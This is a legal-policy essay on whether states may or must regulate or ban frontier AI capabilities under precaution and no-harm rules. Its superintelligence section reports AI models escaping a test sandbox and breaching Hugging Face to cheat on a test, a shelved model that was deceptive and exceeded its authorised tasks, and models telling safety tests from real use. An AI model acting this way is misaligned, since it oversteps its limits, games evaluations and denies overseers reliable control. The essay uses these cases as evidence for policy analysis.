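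Critics of regulation mostly object to precaution as policy. The law professor John McGinnis argues that the benefits of AI are certain and the existential risks are not, so regulation aimed at those risks should wait until regulators know more. Daniel Castro and Michael McLaughlin, of a Washington think tank, expect precaution to slow economic growth and the spread of useful tools. These objections affect how strict a state's duty should be, because a state may consider costs when it chooses its measures, but they do not show that it has no duty. Druzin and colleagues point out that Cass Sunstein, one of precaution's best-known critics, accepts a large margin of safety where a catastrophe is possible and nobody can assign it a probability.

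### Due diligence and harm across borders

States may also have duties regarding AI under older rules that apply whether or not precaution is a general principle. Coco and Dias (2024), in *'Handle with Care'*, rely on two customary rules that protect other states.

The first rule comes from the *Corfu Channel* case. In 1946 two British destroyers hit mines in Albanian waters, and in 1949 the International Court of Justice held that Albania must have known about the mines and should have warned the ships. A state may not knowingly let anyone use its territory for acts that violate other states' rights, and "knowingly" includes cases in which it should have known. Coco and Dias argue that governments cannot claim to be surprised when AI fails in situations it wasn't trained for, since such failures are well documented. If a company uses face recognition abroad on an ethnic group that its software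 was never trained to recognise, its government should have known that the mistakes might harm people. But a state breaks this rule only if an act that violates another state's rights actually takes place.

The second is the no-harm rule, the duty to prevent significant harm to other countries, which the International Court of Justice applied to the climate in 2025. It fits an uncertain catastrophe better because it applies as soon as there is a risk, including what the International Law Commission called a "low probability of causing disastrous harm". In its 2001 articles on the subject, the Commission also expects governments to keep up with scientific and technological change. A government that hosts a leading AI laboratory would therefore have trouble defending a decision not to find out what the laboratory's systems can do.

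Lawyers disagree about whether the rule covers AI. The 2001 articles deal only with physical uses of territory that cause physical damage abroad. But Coco and Dias argue that the rule is older than environmental law, and that states have sometimes recognised other kinds of harm, such as lost revenue or the cost of relocating people. Limiting the rule to physical damage would matter a great deal for a campaign of AI-written election lies, but less for an engineered epidemic or a long blackout, which do physical damage. Even in those cases, a state could argue that training a model is not the kind of activity the articles describe.

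McDonald (2019), then a legal adviser at the British Foreign Office, explains that anyone claiming states owe due diligence on AI must first identify the duty that requires it. Some later writers are cautious for this reason. According to the legal website Just Security, international law "arguably" requires states to take care when they allow people to develop AI agents in their territory. Luo (2026) proposes that states fulfil such duties, "where applicable", by regulating cloud companies, which can identify customers and cut off access to computing power.

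The International Law Commission is now studying the question. Penelope Ridings, a New Zealand barrister, wrote its first report on due diligence, and governments began discussing it at the UN on 26 October 2026. One question in the summary of her lecture on the LCIL International Law Centre Podcast is whether the 2025 climate opinion opened the way to a general duty not to harm other states' rights and interests, or kept due diligence as a standard attached to particular duties. If the Commission finds a general duty and states accept it, the case for applying it to AI will be much stronger. For now, the Commission has asked governments for examples of their practice.

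The no-harm rule has another weakness as a defence against catastrophe. Coco and Dias think a state breaks it only when harm has happened and the state fails to compensate the victims, and compensation would be no use after human extinction. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) considers strict liability and shared compensation funds for AI, which could help after smaller disasters. The International Court of Justice took a more useful view in 2025, saying that the rule applies before any harm occurs, but it was discussing the environment.

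Coco and Dias write that a careful state might assess AI systems from the first idea to their use, test them, keep people involved in decisions and regulate private companies. They think that if nobody can explain how a system reaches its decisions, states should avoid machine learning and perhaps return to older software whose steps programmers can check. Few governments would accept this, since machine learning underlies nearly all modern AI.

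A more established duty applies to weapons. While studying or developing a new weapon, states that joined the 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions must review whether it would be lawful. Coco and Dias think that weapons operating without human control would probably fail the review. The duty is one of the few binding rules that apply to a technology before it exists, but it does not cover a commercial laboratory training a general-purpose model.

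### Permission, duty and justification

Suppose a company plans to train a system that might be able to design new pathogens without human help. Nobody has built such a system, and experts disagree about whether this one would work.

Unless a treaty prevents it, the company's government may ban the project, with or without the precautionary approach. States may also agree on a ban by treaty, and the precautionary approach would give them no additional power to do so. They banned Antarctic mining in a protocol that never mentions precaution. ICT4Peace (2026) proposes a binding agreement limited to extreme cross-border risks, such as losing control of the most advanced systems or misusing them for biological harm. It models this on the rules made after the 2008 financial crisis for banks whose failure would endanger the whole system. Chesterman (2021), in *Weapons of Mass Disruption*, wants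 global red lines against weaponised or uncontainable AI, with an agency modelled on the one for nuclear energy. He also expects any limits to depend on what states choose.

The government probably has a duty to look into the project and regulate it. The right to life supports this duty, at least toward the government's own population, and so does the no-harm rule if it covers AI. The UN human rights office similarly said in 2026 that states should assess and prevent the risks of AI from design to operation, according to CADE's *OHCHR calls for continuous human rights checks across AI lifecycle*. It would be hard to defend a government that had no relevant law, inspected nothing and ignored its own experts' warnings.

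It is much harder to argue that the government must ban the project. Druzin and colleagues rely on the words "shall not" in Principle 15, but these do not prescribe any measure, and human rights courts let states choose how to protect life. A ban could become compulsory if good evidence showed that the system would probably cause mass deaths and that no safeguard would work, because a ban might then be the only way to meet the duty to protect life. No court has yet ruled that a state must ban an AI system for this reason.

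Precaution is most useful to a government that has already decided to act. Suppose a government bans an AI capability, including imports of systems that have it, and the exporting country complains to the WTO that most scientists see no danger. In the 2001 asbestos case, the Appellate Body said that a government may rely in good faith on "divergent, but qualified and respected, opinion" when it sets health policy. This would help a government that sided with the more worried experts, though it would still have to meet the other conditions of the trade rules. The government can also cite precaution in reply to states that want to wait for proof before they negotiate a treaty, but those states can still refuse to sign.

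## Is there enough evidence about AI capabilities that do not yet exist?

Druzin, Boute and Ramsden's argument that states must regulate AI depends on the premise that enough experts are alarmed for AI to count as a threat of serious or irreversible damage. If that premise is wrong, it does not matter whether precaution applies beyond the environment, because there is no threat to take precautions against. People who think a ban would be premature mostly dispute it.

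### The prematurity objection

Jerry Kaplan, who teaches at Stanford, published *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence* in Persuasion in July 2026, with the subtitle "You can't ban something that doesn't exist". He calls the predictions of doom "unsupported speculation" and says that no test separates today's systems from superintelligent ones, so nobody could say what a ban covers.

The complaint predates the current bills. The Carnegie Endowment (2023) called claims that superintelligence was imminent "speculative and technically disputed". In 2024, as Druzin and colleagues recount, the Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group, said that a California safety bill would make developers write "speculative fiction about imagined threats of machines run amok". The legislature's own analysis had described the bill's target as AI models "not yet known to exist". Inside Telecom's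 *Banning Superintelligent AI Is a Terrible Idea* reports a similar argument from Daniel Castro, the think-tank critic of precaution, that superintelligent systems do not exist and may never resemble what the public fears.

These writers argue mainly about policy, but their objection is stronger as a point of law. A state has to take an uncertain risk into account only if there are "plausible indications" of it, the threshold that the seabed judges set in 2011. EU judges call a risk below that threshold purely hypothetical. Most of the indications that courts have accepted came from things people could observe. The tuna stock had shrunk, and resistant bacteria already existed when ministers banned Pfizer's antibiotic. Even in Alpharma's case, ministers could reason from similar drugs that farmers were already using.

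No direct evidence exists of what an unbuilt AI capability would do, so anyone predicting its effects has to extrapolate from systems that lack the property that is supposed to make it dangerous. Expert alarm does not supply that evidence, because experts are also guessing about something nobody has seen.

Kaplan argues that governments should regulate what people do with existing systems. He wants government standards, and he wants independent experts to test the most powerful systems before release. His objection does not depend on superintelligence being impossible.

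### The activity under way

Supporters of early action reply that a court would look for the risk in the activity already under way, the development of increasingly powerful AI systems, rather than in capabilities that do not yet exist. The International Court of Justice said in 2025 that the duty to prevent environmental harm applies even where no harm has yet occurred. The seabed judges set their threshold for an industry that had not begun commercial mining.

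Suppose a firm is breeding grass for golf courses, and each generation spreads faster than the last. No generation could yet survive in a wild meadow, so the firm can truthfully say that it has no invasive grass. A regulator would still look at the trend across generations and at what invasive grasses have done elsewhere, and might find plausible indications of risk. If the firm had bred only one generation, which barely grew, the regulator would have just a theory. The reply therefore depends on the evidence from AI development so far, but it does not show that this evidence is good enough.

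*Against radical skepticism about future technologies* (Häggström, 2026) answers a philosophical version of the objection. Häggström's colleague Anandi Hattiangadi had argued that nobody knows how to build machines smarter than people, so the prediction that such machines will soon exist is "purely speculative" and no cause for concern. Häggström replies that this reasoning would dismiss every technology that nobody has built yet. In September 1933 the physicist Ernest Rutherford called drawing power from atoms "moonshine". The next day Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. In August 1939 Szilard and Einstein warned President Roosevelt about atomic weapons in a letter, and Häggström thinks it would be crazy to say that the letter had no rational basis because the bomb did not yet exist.

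He is right about the letter, but the history also supports the other side. In 1933 Szilard had the idea of a chain reaction but knew of no element that would work. By August 1939 chemists had split uranium, and physicists had found that it released the neutrons a chain reaction needs. Nobody had a bomb in either year, but plausible indications that somebody could make one existed only in 1939.

Some supporters want to act without waiting for such indications. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* argues that nobody can reliably predict when AI systems will develop dangerous capabilities, so governments should set conservative limits and stop before anyone has trained such a system. Miotti (2026), in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, urges governments to act now "instead of waiting for another warning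 shot". Unpredictability is a good reason for a wide safety margin once a danger is recognised, but it is not itself an indication of danger, because any poorly understood technology is hard to predict.

Druzin and colleagues point out that precaution also covers threats whose existence scientists dispute, and they put human extinction through AI in this category. But scientists can disagree about a threat when the evidence is strong or when there is almost none, so their disagreement alone does not show that the threat has passed the evidence threshold.

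### How long "does not yet exist" stays true

In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* described two attacks that the company's researchers had found with an AI model. One seriously weakened HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to withstand quantum computers. The other was a new attack on a simplified version of AES, the most widely used symmetric cipher. Neither affected any system in use. If a government had asked in August whether AI could find weaknesses in the cryptography people rely on, someone could have answered that no such capability was publicly known.

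That answer was out of date by 5 December. In a joint statement with OpenAI, Anthropic (2026) announced that researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in "some of the cryptography that protects the internet" while testing unreleased models. The companies say the weaknesses are not an immediate threat to the public and do not affect the newest US standards. But they now plan to move their own systems to those standards in the first half of 2027, a move that had been several years away.

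Little more than four months separated the two announcements, and the real gap may have been shorter, because the companies are not publishing exactly when they made the discoveries. "Does not yet exist" can therefore mean only that nobody outside a few companies knows about it. Sometimes even the developer is unsure. Bilge (2026) reports in *Nobody Is Prepared for Superintelligent AI*, an article for the campaign group ControlAI, that OpenAI announced in August that it could no longer rule out "critical" hacking capabilities, the most dangerous rating in its own framework, in one of its models. A government that defends inaction by saying that nobody has built a capability needs to have asked the companies, because the International Court of Justice has said that due diligence over environmental harm includes actively seeking information.

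The episode is weaker as an argument for a ban. The companies found the flaws by testing their models, told the US government and gave defenders time to prepare. They also cite the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, who thinks that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. An opponent of bans could fairly say that close monitoring worked. But its success depended on two companies choosing to report what they found, and on the danger developing slowly enough to allow repairs.

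Assurances that a capability is far off have also proved wrong. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. In 2025 he predicted that AI would score 32 per cent on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, by the end of 2026. He was more optimistic than most forecasters, but AI reached 94 per cent by September. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate was that AI would not solve a famous open problem in mathematics until about 2054. Todd reports that by October 2026 it had solved hundreds of important open problems. He found that the general public and superforecasters, people with excellent records at predicting world events, underestimated progress the most, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic.

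Forecasters did better on 2025 alone. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports that the median forecast for FrontierMath was 40 per cent and the result was 40.7 per cent. The one large miss was on a hacking test, where forecasters were 20 percentage points too low.

The second International AI Safety Report, published in February 2026, concluded that AI progress up to 2030 could slow, level off or accelerate, according to CADE's *Second International AI Safety Report 2026 warns of expanding capabilities*. The report is the closest thing AI has to the climate assessments that judges relied on. More than 100 experts wrote it under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, with an advisory panel that included nominees from more than 30 countries and international organisations, according to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities,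 Risks, and Safeguards*.

Fast progress on tests also does not show that harm will follow as fast. Todd notes that most forecasters, himself included, correctly expected AI to have no large effect on economic output or employment by now. The legal threshold concerns harm, so rapidly rising test scores are only part of the evidence a government needs.

### Help with novel biological weapons

It is uncertain how much AI would help people design a new and deadly virus. Nobody doubts that such a virus would do terrible harm, and even Kaplan accepts that people could use AI to design one, though he adds that the danger exists without AI.

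The best measurement comes from Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience and gave them 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks to work through five tasks that together model how to make a virus from a known genetic sequence. Everyone could use the internet, and a randomly chosen half could also use the best AI models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that companies add to block dangerous requests.

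Of the 77 people with AI, four (5.2 per cent) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent). Neither this difference nor the difference on any single task was statistically significant. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any AI model. Before the trial, subject experts and superforecasters had expected 27 per cent of the AI group and 12 per cent of the other group to succeed. Forecasters who had underestimated how quickly AI test scores would rise thus overestimated what novices could do in a laboratory.

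Opponents of early bans can reasonably cite this trial, but it does not prove that AI gives no help. So few people finished that even if AI had doubled the odds of success, the trial would have had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting it. People with AI got further at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps. When the researchers pooled all the tasks afterwards, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 (a slight hindrance) to 2.62.

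The trial also tested something different from the feared capability. The participants were novices, the virus was already known, and the models dated from mid-2025. Help with a novel weapon would probably matter most to trained biologists, who can tell good advice from bad. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their results as an estimate of the worst case.

There is some evidence about more specialised systems. Fattahi (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a commentary on the Safety Report, reports that 23 per cent of high-performing biological AI tools have potential for misuse. This does not mean that those tools can produce a weapon. But Fattahi also reports that models are learning to tell safety tests from real use, so a reassuring test result is weaker evidence of safety than it seems.

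This capability passes the threshold. The harm is well understood, there is tentative experimental evidence that AI provides some help, and the researchers who measured that help do not think they have found its upper limit. The evidence is stronger than it would be for a purely hypothetical risk, but too thin to show how large AI's contribution would be, which a government would need to know to justify a strict measure.

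### AI that largely builds its successors

Companies are closest to this capability and have published figures on it. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that its model Claude led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1 per cent in February. Anthropic based the estimate on ratings from its own models.

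Google DeepMind, by contrast, reported no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, according to an October 2026 article in Decrypt, a technology news site. AI wrote most of the company's production code, but about 88 per cent of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. In late November, however, The News International reported that Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the laboratory's leaders, had said that AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in recent gains.

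These reports do not necessarily conflict, because Anthropic estimated how much of the work AI leads, while Google DeepMind measured how fast its models improve. If researchers spend most of their time waiting for computers to finish training runs, AI can take over the coding without speeding up the research much. Kavukcuoglu's remark is harder to reconcile with his own company's October finding, unless the position changed within weeks.

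Kaplan calls autonomous, step-by-step self-improvement by AI "entirely feasible" but compares it to decades of progress in programming languages. He argues that any such process levels off, giving the example of a browser, which can load a page faster and faster but never before the user asks for it. This is a good argument against unlimited improvement, but it does not show where the limit is. The people Kaplan is answering would still worry about a process that levelled off far above human ability.

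The indications that this capability is coming are therefore strong, and a government could hardly dismiss them. But the threshold requires plausible indications of harm, and an AI system that designs another AI system injures nobody by doing so. The harm would have to come from what the successor can do, or from people losing the ability to check it. Faster development does leave less time to test each model, as supporters of a ban can point out, but the damage would still come from the untested model. On its own, AI that builds its successors probably fails the threshold, even though it is the closest of the three capabilities to existing. It matters mainly as evidence about whether AI could grow beyond human control.

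### Superintelligence beyond human control

To establish this risk, supporters of a ban have to show that AI could come to far exceed people's abilities and that people could not then control it. The forecasting record and the figures on AI-led research support the first point, though the Safety Report leaves open whether progress will continue.

Most of the evidence on control is from 2026. In July, OpenAI models inadvertently hacked the AI company Hugging Face. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), OpenAI later said it could have reacted sooner to prevent it. Kaplan explains that OpenAI had switched off safeguards for a test and told the system to pursue advanced hacking. The system broke out of its test environment and entered Hugging Face's systems to look for material that would help it cheat on the test. Kaplan finds it reassuring that the system then finished its assigned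 task and reported the results instead of pursuing goals of its own.

Kaplan's reading of the hack counters the fear that machines will spontaneously turn against people, but the system still pursued a goal its makers had given it by doing something they had not authorised. It could cause a disaster that way without a will of its own. However, Hugging Face detected the intrusion and both companies repaired the flaws, so people stayed in control of the outcome.

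Companies have also held models back. Reuters, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported in September that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. The model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model does what its makers intend. It was more deceptive and had trouble staying within its authorised tasks. In November, Axios reported that many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely, and that both companies had found models hard to contain or control in internal tests.

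Kaplan suspects that alarming stories about Anthropic's models are useful publicity for a company about to sell shares. That may be true of some announcements, but it doesn't explain well why a company would shelve a product, which costs money. A better objection is that the shelved model is evidence that the tests work, since OpenAI noticed the problem before the public had the model.

Whether this evidence is enough depends on how a court reads "plausible indications", which no court has defined. On a narrow reading, there must be signs of the feared harm itself, or of something that works in much the same way. The evidence about superintelligence fails this test, because no AI system has caused anything like a permanent loss of human control. Getting from a shelved model to human extinction means assuming that abilities keep growing, that the control problems grow with them, that a system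 does something disastrous and that nobody can stop it. When EU judges let ministers reason from one antibiotic to another, the inference had only one step.

On a wide reading, a reasoned inference is enough if observations and qualified experts support it. This reading fits the seabed judges' wording better, because they wrote the test for situations where evidence is insufficient and asked only for indications of *potential* risks. The climate opinions also support it, since the International Court of Justice weighs probability together with severity, and the Inter-American Court treated tipping points as a reason to act although researchers are unsure where they lie. But those judges could start from warming that scientists had already measured, and no court has accepted the severity of a harm as a substitute for evidence of it. The wide reading is probably the better one, but a government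 that relied on it for superintelligence would be asking judges to accept a longer chain of inference than they ever have.

A government arguing for a ban would do better to make a modest claim. There are already plausible indications that developers can lose control of AI agents for a time, and that some of their newest models are harder to keep within limits. The government could support a case based on these failures with incidents and test results, but it would have to prove much more if it adopted the preamble to the draft treaty against superintelligence, which treats human extinction as the certain result.

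## What goes wrong when environmental precaution is applied to AI capabilities?

A government with good evidence that some AI systems are dangerous would still have to write a workable rule, and most precedents it could copy concern pollution, fishing or mining. Those precedents fit AI badly in at least six ways, though some of these matter less than they seem to.

### Banning what developers may not know they are making

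A captain who pours iron into the sea does so knowingly, and an inspector could easily describe the offence, but an AI developer can produce a forbidden capability without aiming for it. Anthropic did not train its model Claude Mythos Preview specifically to hack, according to Digital Watch's *Claude Mythos Preview sets new benchmark for AI capability*. The skill came from general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy. A rule against building hacking systems would have given little guidance to a company trying to make a model better at programming.

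Some campaigners would solve this by banning any AI that could lead to human extinction. In *The Problem with Defining an "AGI Ban" by Outcome (a lawyer's take)* (2025), Hernandez, a lawyer, objects that such a rule could take effect only after humanity was extinct. She wants to ban measurable precursors instead, such as a system's ability to copy itself without help, and to hold developers liable regardless of intent. She bases this approach on nuclear arms control, which uses thresholds such as 8 kilograms of plutonium or 25 kilograms of highly enriched uranium.

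This is the best reply, but a finding that an AI system can deceive people depends on the test used, unlike the weight of plutonium, which is the same whoever measures it. A developer can also adjust a model until it scores just below the limit. Hernandez herself worries about this and compares it to multinationals that avoid tax while staying just within the law.

She also warns that politicians will fall back on limits on computing power, which she considers a blunt substitute. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* describes limits based on what the trained system can do as preferable, but it restricts computing power and research into better algorithms instead. A regulator can count calculations before training starts, but it can test a capability only after somebody has created it. However, a computing limit also catches harmless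 systems and misses small dangerous ones. A list of forbidden traits can be too broad as well, which was Reason's complaint about the Sanders and Casar bill.

*The Precautionary Principle, Safety Regulation, and AI* (2024), from the American think tank AEI, argues instead that risk rules derived from precaution do not suit general-purpose models, so governments should regulate particular applications case by case. That could work well for software that reads X-rays, but it would do nothing about a system that became dangerous in a laboratory before anyone had applied it.

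### No natural state to protect

Environmental regulators can usually compare a damaged place with its earlier state, because a place left alone, such as an Antarctic bay where nobody opens a mine, stays roughly as it was. AI has no such baseline, because labour markets, schools and elections were changing long before it arrived. A rule against disturbing them would also have banned earlier technologies such as the telephone.

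Sunstein (2003) argues in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* that the baseline misleads people even in environmental cases. People dislike losses more than they like equal gains, and they tend to believe that nature is benign, so they notice the harm a new technology might do and overlook the harm it might prevent. Bostrom (2026) makes a similar argument about superintelligence in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. He writes that no option is risk-free, because 170,000 people die every day of disease, ageing and other causes, and other dangerous technologies will keep appearing. He compares humanity to a heart patient who is considering a risky operation and may die while waiting for a better surgeon.

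A rule against the worst outcomes, though, hardly needs a natural baseline, because nearly everyone would agree that people should stay alive and keep the power to reverse their governments' decisions. Precaution has also worked before without a pristine starting point. The tuna order protected a stock that fleets had already depleted, and the EU's antibiotics ban protected the usefulness of medicines. The missing baseline is therefore a serious problem for a ban on AI that might upset the labour market, but a small one for a ban on AI that might escape human control. Bostrom's point that waiting leads to deaths still applies.

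### No agreed way to measure the danger

Judges in the climate cases could rely on temperature records and on reports that governments had approved. AI researchers have test scores, which can't measure further improvement once a model reaches the maximum. Mythos Preview scored 100 per cent on Cybench, a hacking test, at its first attempt, so the test can no longer distinguish it from a stronger model.

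In *The Precautionary Principle and the Innovation Principle*, the economist Kim Kaivanto (2025) models how a regulator should decide when evidence is weak. The regulator could mistakenly block a harmless technology or allow a harmful one. If wrongly blocking the technology would do far less harm than wrongly allowing it, the regulator should stop it (a red light). If wrongly blocking it would do far more harm, the regulator should let it through (a green light). In between, the regulator should wait and monitor (an amber light).

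The amber range exists only because the evidence can help to tell harmful technologies from harmless ones. If people think the evidence is worthless, the range disappears, and each side chooses a ban or free development according to which mistake it thinks would be worse. Kaivanto expects this to polarise society into interest groups, even if none of them holds a value that it refuses to trade off. Much of the argument about superintelligence fits this description.

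Supporters of early action can reply that precaution exists for cases like this, where the evidence is incomplete. If the evidence on AI were as strong as the climate record, a ban would be prevention rather than precaution. The North Sea ministers accepted in 1987 that they might have to act before anyone had proved a causal link.

Measurement is also improving. AISI, Britain's AI Security Institute, has tracked the hacking ability of AI models since 2023 with progressively harder tests. Two years before AISI assessed Mythos Preview, the best models could barely complete beginner tasks. In controlled tests, Mythos Preview carried out multi-stage attacks on vulnerable networks when given network access and told to attack. A government could present that trend to a court, but it could not yet convert a test score into an amount of damage, as fisheries scientists can convert a catch in tonnes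 into an effect on the fish stock.

### Studying the danger by creating it

An impact assessment is possible only if someone can predict a project's effects. Oceanographers can estimate where ten tonnes of iron added to the ocean will drift. Developers of a large AI model would have to predict its abilities before training it, but they often discover those abilities only afterwards.

Tests after training can also come too early. *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, from the security think tank IST, reports that Anthropic added a 24-hour review of the model's alignment before letting it work more widely as an agent inside the company. The most worrying behaviour appeared only later, when staff were already using the model under monitoring. Nearly all the severe incidents involved earlier versions, and Anthropic describes the final version as greatly improved.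 But a regulator who relied on the review alone would have missed those incidents.

A research exception like the one for ocean fertilization would make it harder to apply precaution to AI capabilities, because it would let a laboratory build the system that the ban was meant to prevent.

Kaivanto's answer is the regulatory sandbox, in which a firm tests its product for a limited time and on a small scale while the regulator watches. Because a mistake would do little damage, the regulator can stay in the amber range and learn. A sandbox works when harm depends on the number of people exposed. A medical chatbot that gives bad advice to 200 volunteers can harm only those 200 and perhaps their families. Sandboxes work much less well for a system that might leave them, as OpenAI's models left their test environment in July 2026. Kaivanto notes that the limits of sandboxes matter particularly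 for general-purpose AI.

A better reply is to limit how capable the models studied under the exception can be. Just as biologists can study single mirror molecules without making a mirror bacterium, AI researchers could study deception or self-copying in weaker models, and the rules could require results at one capability level before anyone builds models at the next. But some dangerous behaviour may appear only in the strongest models, and researchers would then be preparing for the wrong thing.

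### What a ban would give up

Antarctic mining was easy to give up because nobody had found a deposit worth mining, but more capable AI has expected benefits. After Sanders and Casar announced their bill, the think tank ITIF (2026) said that more capable systems could speed up medical breakthroughs and scientific research, raise productivity and lower costs for families. Ethics Unwrapped, a teaching project at the University of Texas, says that AI has already helped with vaccine development and the modelling of protein folding.

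Bostrom estimates the loss by supposing that people alive today would live another 40 years on average without superintelligence. With it, medicine might hold everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, and they would live about 1,400 more years on average. Launching superintelligence at once would then raise average life expectancy as long as the chance of it killing everybody was below about 97 per cent, because a 3 per cent chance of 1,400 years gives an expected 42 years.

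Nearly all of this result comes from the 1,400-year figure. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the same formula would put the limit at one third. The average also hides that, at the limit, people would be accepting a 97 per cent chance that everyone dies within moments of each other, including those who never agreed to the gamble. The calculation counts only people already alive, and Bostrom acknowledges that very long delays can be best if future generations count and the delay makes extinction less likely. Häggström, who defended early warnings about unbuilt technology, calls the general case for speeding up AI "abhorrent". Under many of Bostrom's assumptions, however, the best course is to develop the technology quickly and then pause briefly before full deployment.

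A simpler reply to ITIF is that a ban on one capability gives up only the benefits that depend on it. A program that predicts the shapes of proteins, for example, does not have to be able to copy itself across the internet. A narrow ban would therefore sacrifice far less than a general halt. However, narrow bans are the hardest to define, and a cap on computing power, which is easy to define, would sacrifice much more.

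### Who would still be building

An AI ban that bound only cautious countries would face the same problem as a pause on seabed mining without the United States, and it could be worse than no ban. Mining does about the same damage to a nodule field whichever company does it, but a dangerous AI system might be more dangerous if its developers took fewer precautions.

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who has long criticised the AI industry, opposes the American bill. Marcus (2026), in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, says the world may need a temporary pause, perhaps of several years, and a government agency for AI. He objects to a permanent ban adopted by one country alone.

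In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), the economist Li Gan uses estimates from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, which puts the leading country four to eight months ahead of its closest rival. If the leader stopped, the rival would need about a year to catch up. Gan asks whether a year is long enough to keep the monthly risk of catastrophe below a fixed ceiling of roughly 1 per cent.

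In his scenario, the most dangerous stretch of development takes 18 months at full speed, so a laboratory with a year to spare has 30 months. Meeting the ceiling takes at least 17.2 months, even if the laboratory devotes all its computing power to safety research. If that research is less than about 57 per cent as productive as he assumes, meeting the ceiling takes longer than 30 months, and no policy can both meet it and keep the lead. A unilateral pause therefore has some value, but only up to about a year.

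A longer pause would need an agreement. LawAI's *How to Make an AI Deal With China* proposes that the United States give China equal access to the world's supply of computer chips. In return, China would ban recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that builds better AI, and both countries would together slow the development of the most advanced systems. By the paper's own account, America would probably have to give up its lead, and the deal would meet significant resistance. But the two governments have a reason to cooperate that rival mining companies lack. A company can still sell the nickel after wrecking a distant seabed, but a country that loses control of its own AI would be among the first to suffer.

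### Sunstein's objection

Sunstein mainly objects that precaution "leads in no direction at all". Every option creates some risk, including doing nothing, so a rule against creating risk forbids all of them. A ban on AI that can design pathogens might also prevent someone from building a system that designs vaccines. If the uncertain harm of designed pathogens is enough to justify the ban, the uncertain harm of having no vaccine is enough to forbid it.

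He objects to reversing the burden of proof, so his objection doesn't apply to Principle 15. But anyone who wants a capability to stay illegal until its makers prove it safe has to answer it. Druzin and colleagues treat the objection as a reason to ask whether cost-benefit analysis has a role.

One way to keep precaution from forbidding both a ban and the lack of one is to apply it only to catastrophes from which there is no recovery. Most side effects of a ban would then not count against it under the rule. Slower medical progress, for example, is a serious loss, but society can survive it and change course. The problem returns only if the ban itself might lead to catastrophe, for example by leaving people without an AI system that could have stopped an engineered plague, or by allowing a hostile state to develop superintelligence first. Supporters of a ban then have to compare two catastrophes,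 and the rule provides no way to judge which is more likely.

A second answer concerns consequences nobody has thought of. *Decision Theory with Degree of Membership in the State Space* (2026) quotes the economists Grant and Quiggin, who consider a regulator choosing between an option whose consequences are well understood and one full of "unknown unknowns". If most surprises are unpleasant, an analysis that counts only known risks will make the poorly understood option look better than it is. This matters more for superintelligence, which nobody has lived alongside, than for going without a new medicine, which people roughly understand. But the argument assumes that surprises are mostly unpleasant, and someone who expects AI to produce miracles could use the same reasoning to argue against a ban.

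The third answer is to choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad, which decision theorists call maximin. Sunstein discusses it in a later essay, *‘We simply do not know’*, with an example from the philosopher Stephen Gardiner. Option A brings either $100 or a bullet. Option B brings either $50 or a slap on the wrist. If nobody can say how likely each result is, B is the sensible choice, because its worst result is much milder.

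Gardiner borrowed his conditions for using maximin from John Rawls: nobody can assign reliable probabilities, the chooser cares little about the gains given up, and the other options have unacceptable worst outcomes. Gardiner adds that the threat must be realistic. Superintelligence plausibly meets the conditions about probabilities and worst outcomes, but hardly the one about gains. Sunstein says that eliminating AI's worst cases would also lose "extraordinary gains" in money, health and safety. He also notes that earlier writers applied maximin to nuclear power and genetically modified crops, examples he thinks now look badly dated.

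As a general policy, maximin could also lead a government facing twenty potential catastrophes of unknown probability to spend everything on the first, leaving nothing for a lesser but still terrible hazard with a 90 per cent chance of happening. In *Maximin*, Sunstein (2020) called the rule "a terrible idea" for most regulation, but he made exceptions, such as when the worst cases are very bad and not improbable.

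Sunstein's later essay is more sympathetic to precaution. He argues that a regulator who cannot assign probabilities can still ask how much worse one worst case is than the other, and how much a precaution would give up. He concludes that it is reasonable to take strong protective measures against a genuine catastrophe of unknown probability if waiting to learn more would be imprudent. He includes AI among his examples but does not say that the measure should be a ban.

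### When does waiting pay?

An example with invented numbers illustrates what the disagreement depends on. Suppose a government can allow a new AI capability now or after a five-year moratorium. A catastrophe would reduce human welfare by 1,000 units. Delay would certainly cause some loss, because cures and other benefits would arrive five years late. The expected loss from proceeding is the probability of catastrophe times 1,000. The expected loss from the moratorium is the loss from delay, plus 1,000 times the probability of catastrophe that remains after five years.

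| Invented case | Chance of catastrophe now | Chance after five years | Cost of delay | Expected loss: proceed | Expected loss: moratorium | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 10% | 5% | 20 | 100 | 70 | Moratorium |
| Catastrophe less likely | 1% | 0.5% | 20 | 10 | 25 | Proceed |
| Catastrophe less likely, delay cheap | 1% | 0.5% | 2 | 10 | 7 | Moratorium |
| Delay expensive | 10% | 5% | 80 | 100 | 130 | Proceed |
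| Delay teaches nothing | 10% | 10% | 20 | 100 | 120 | Proceed |
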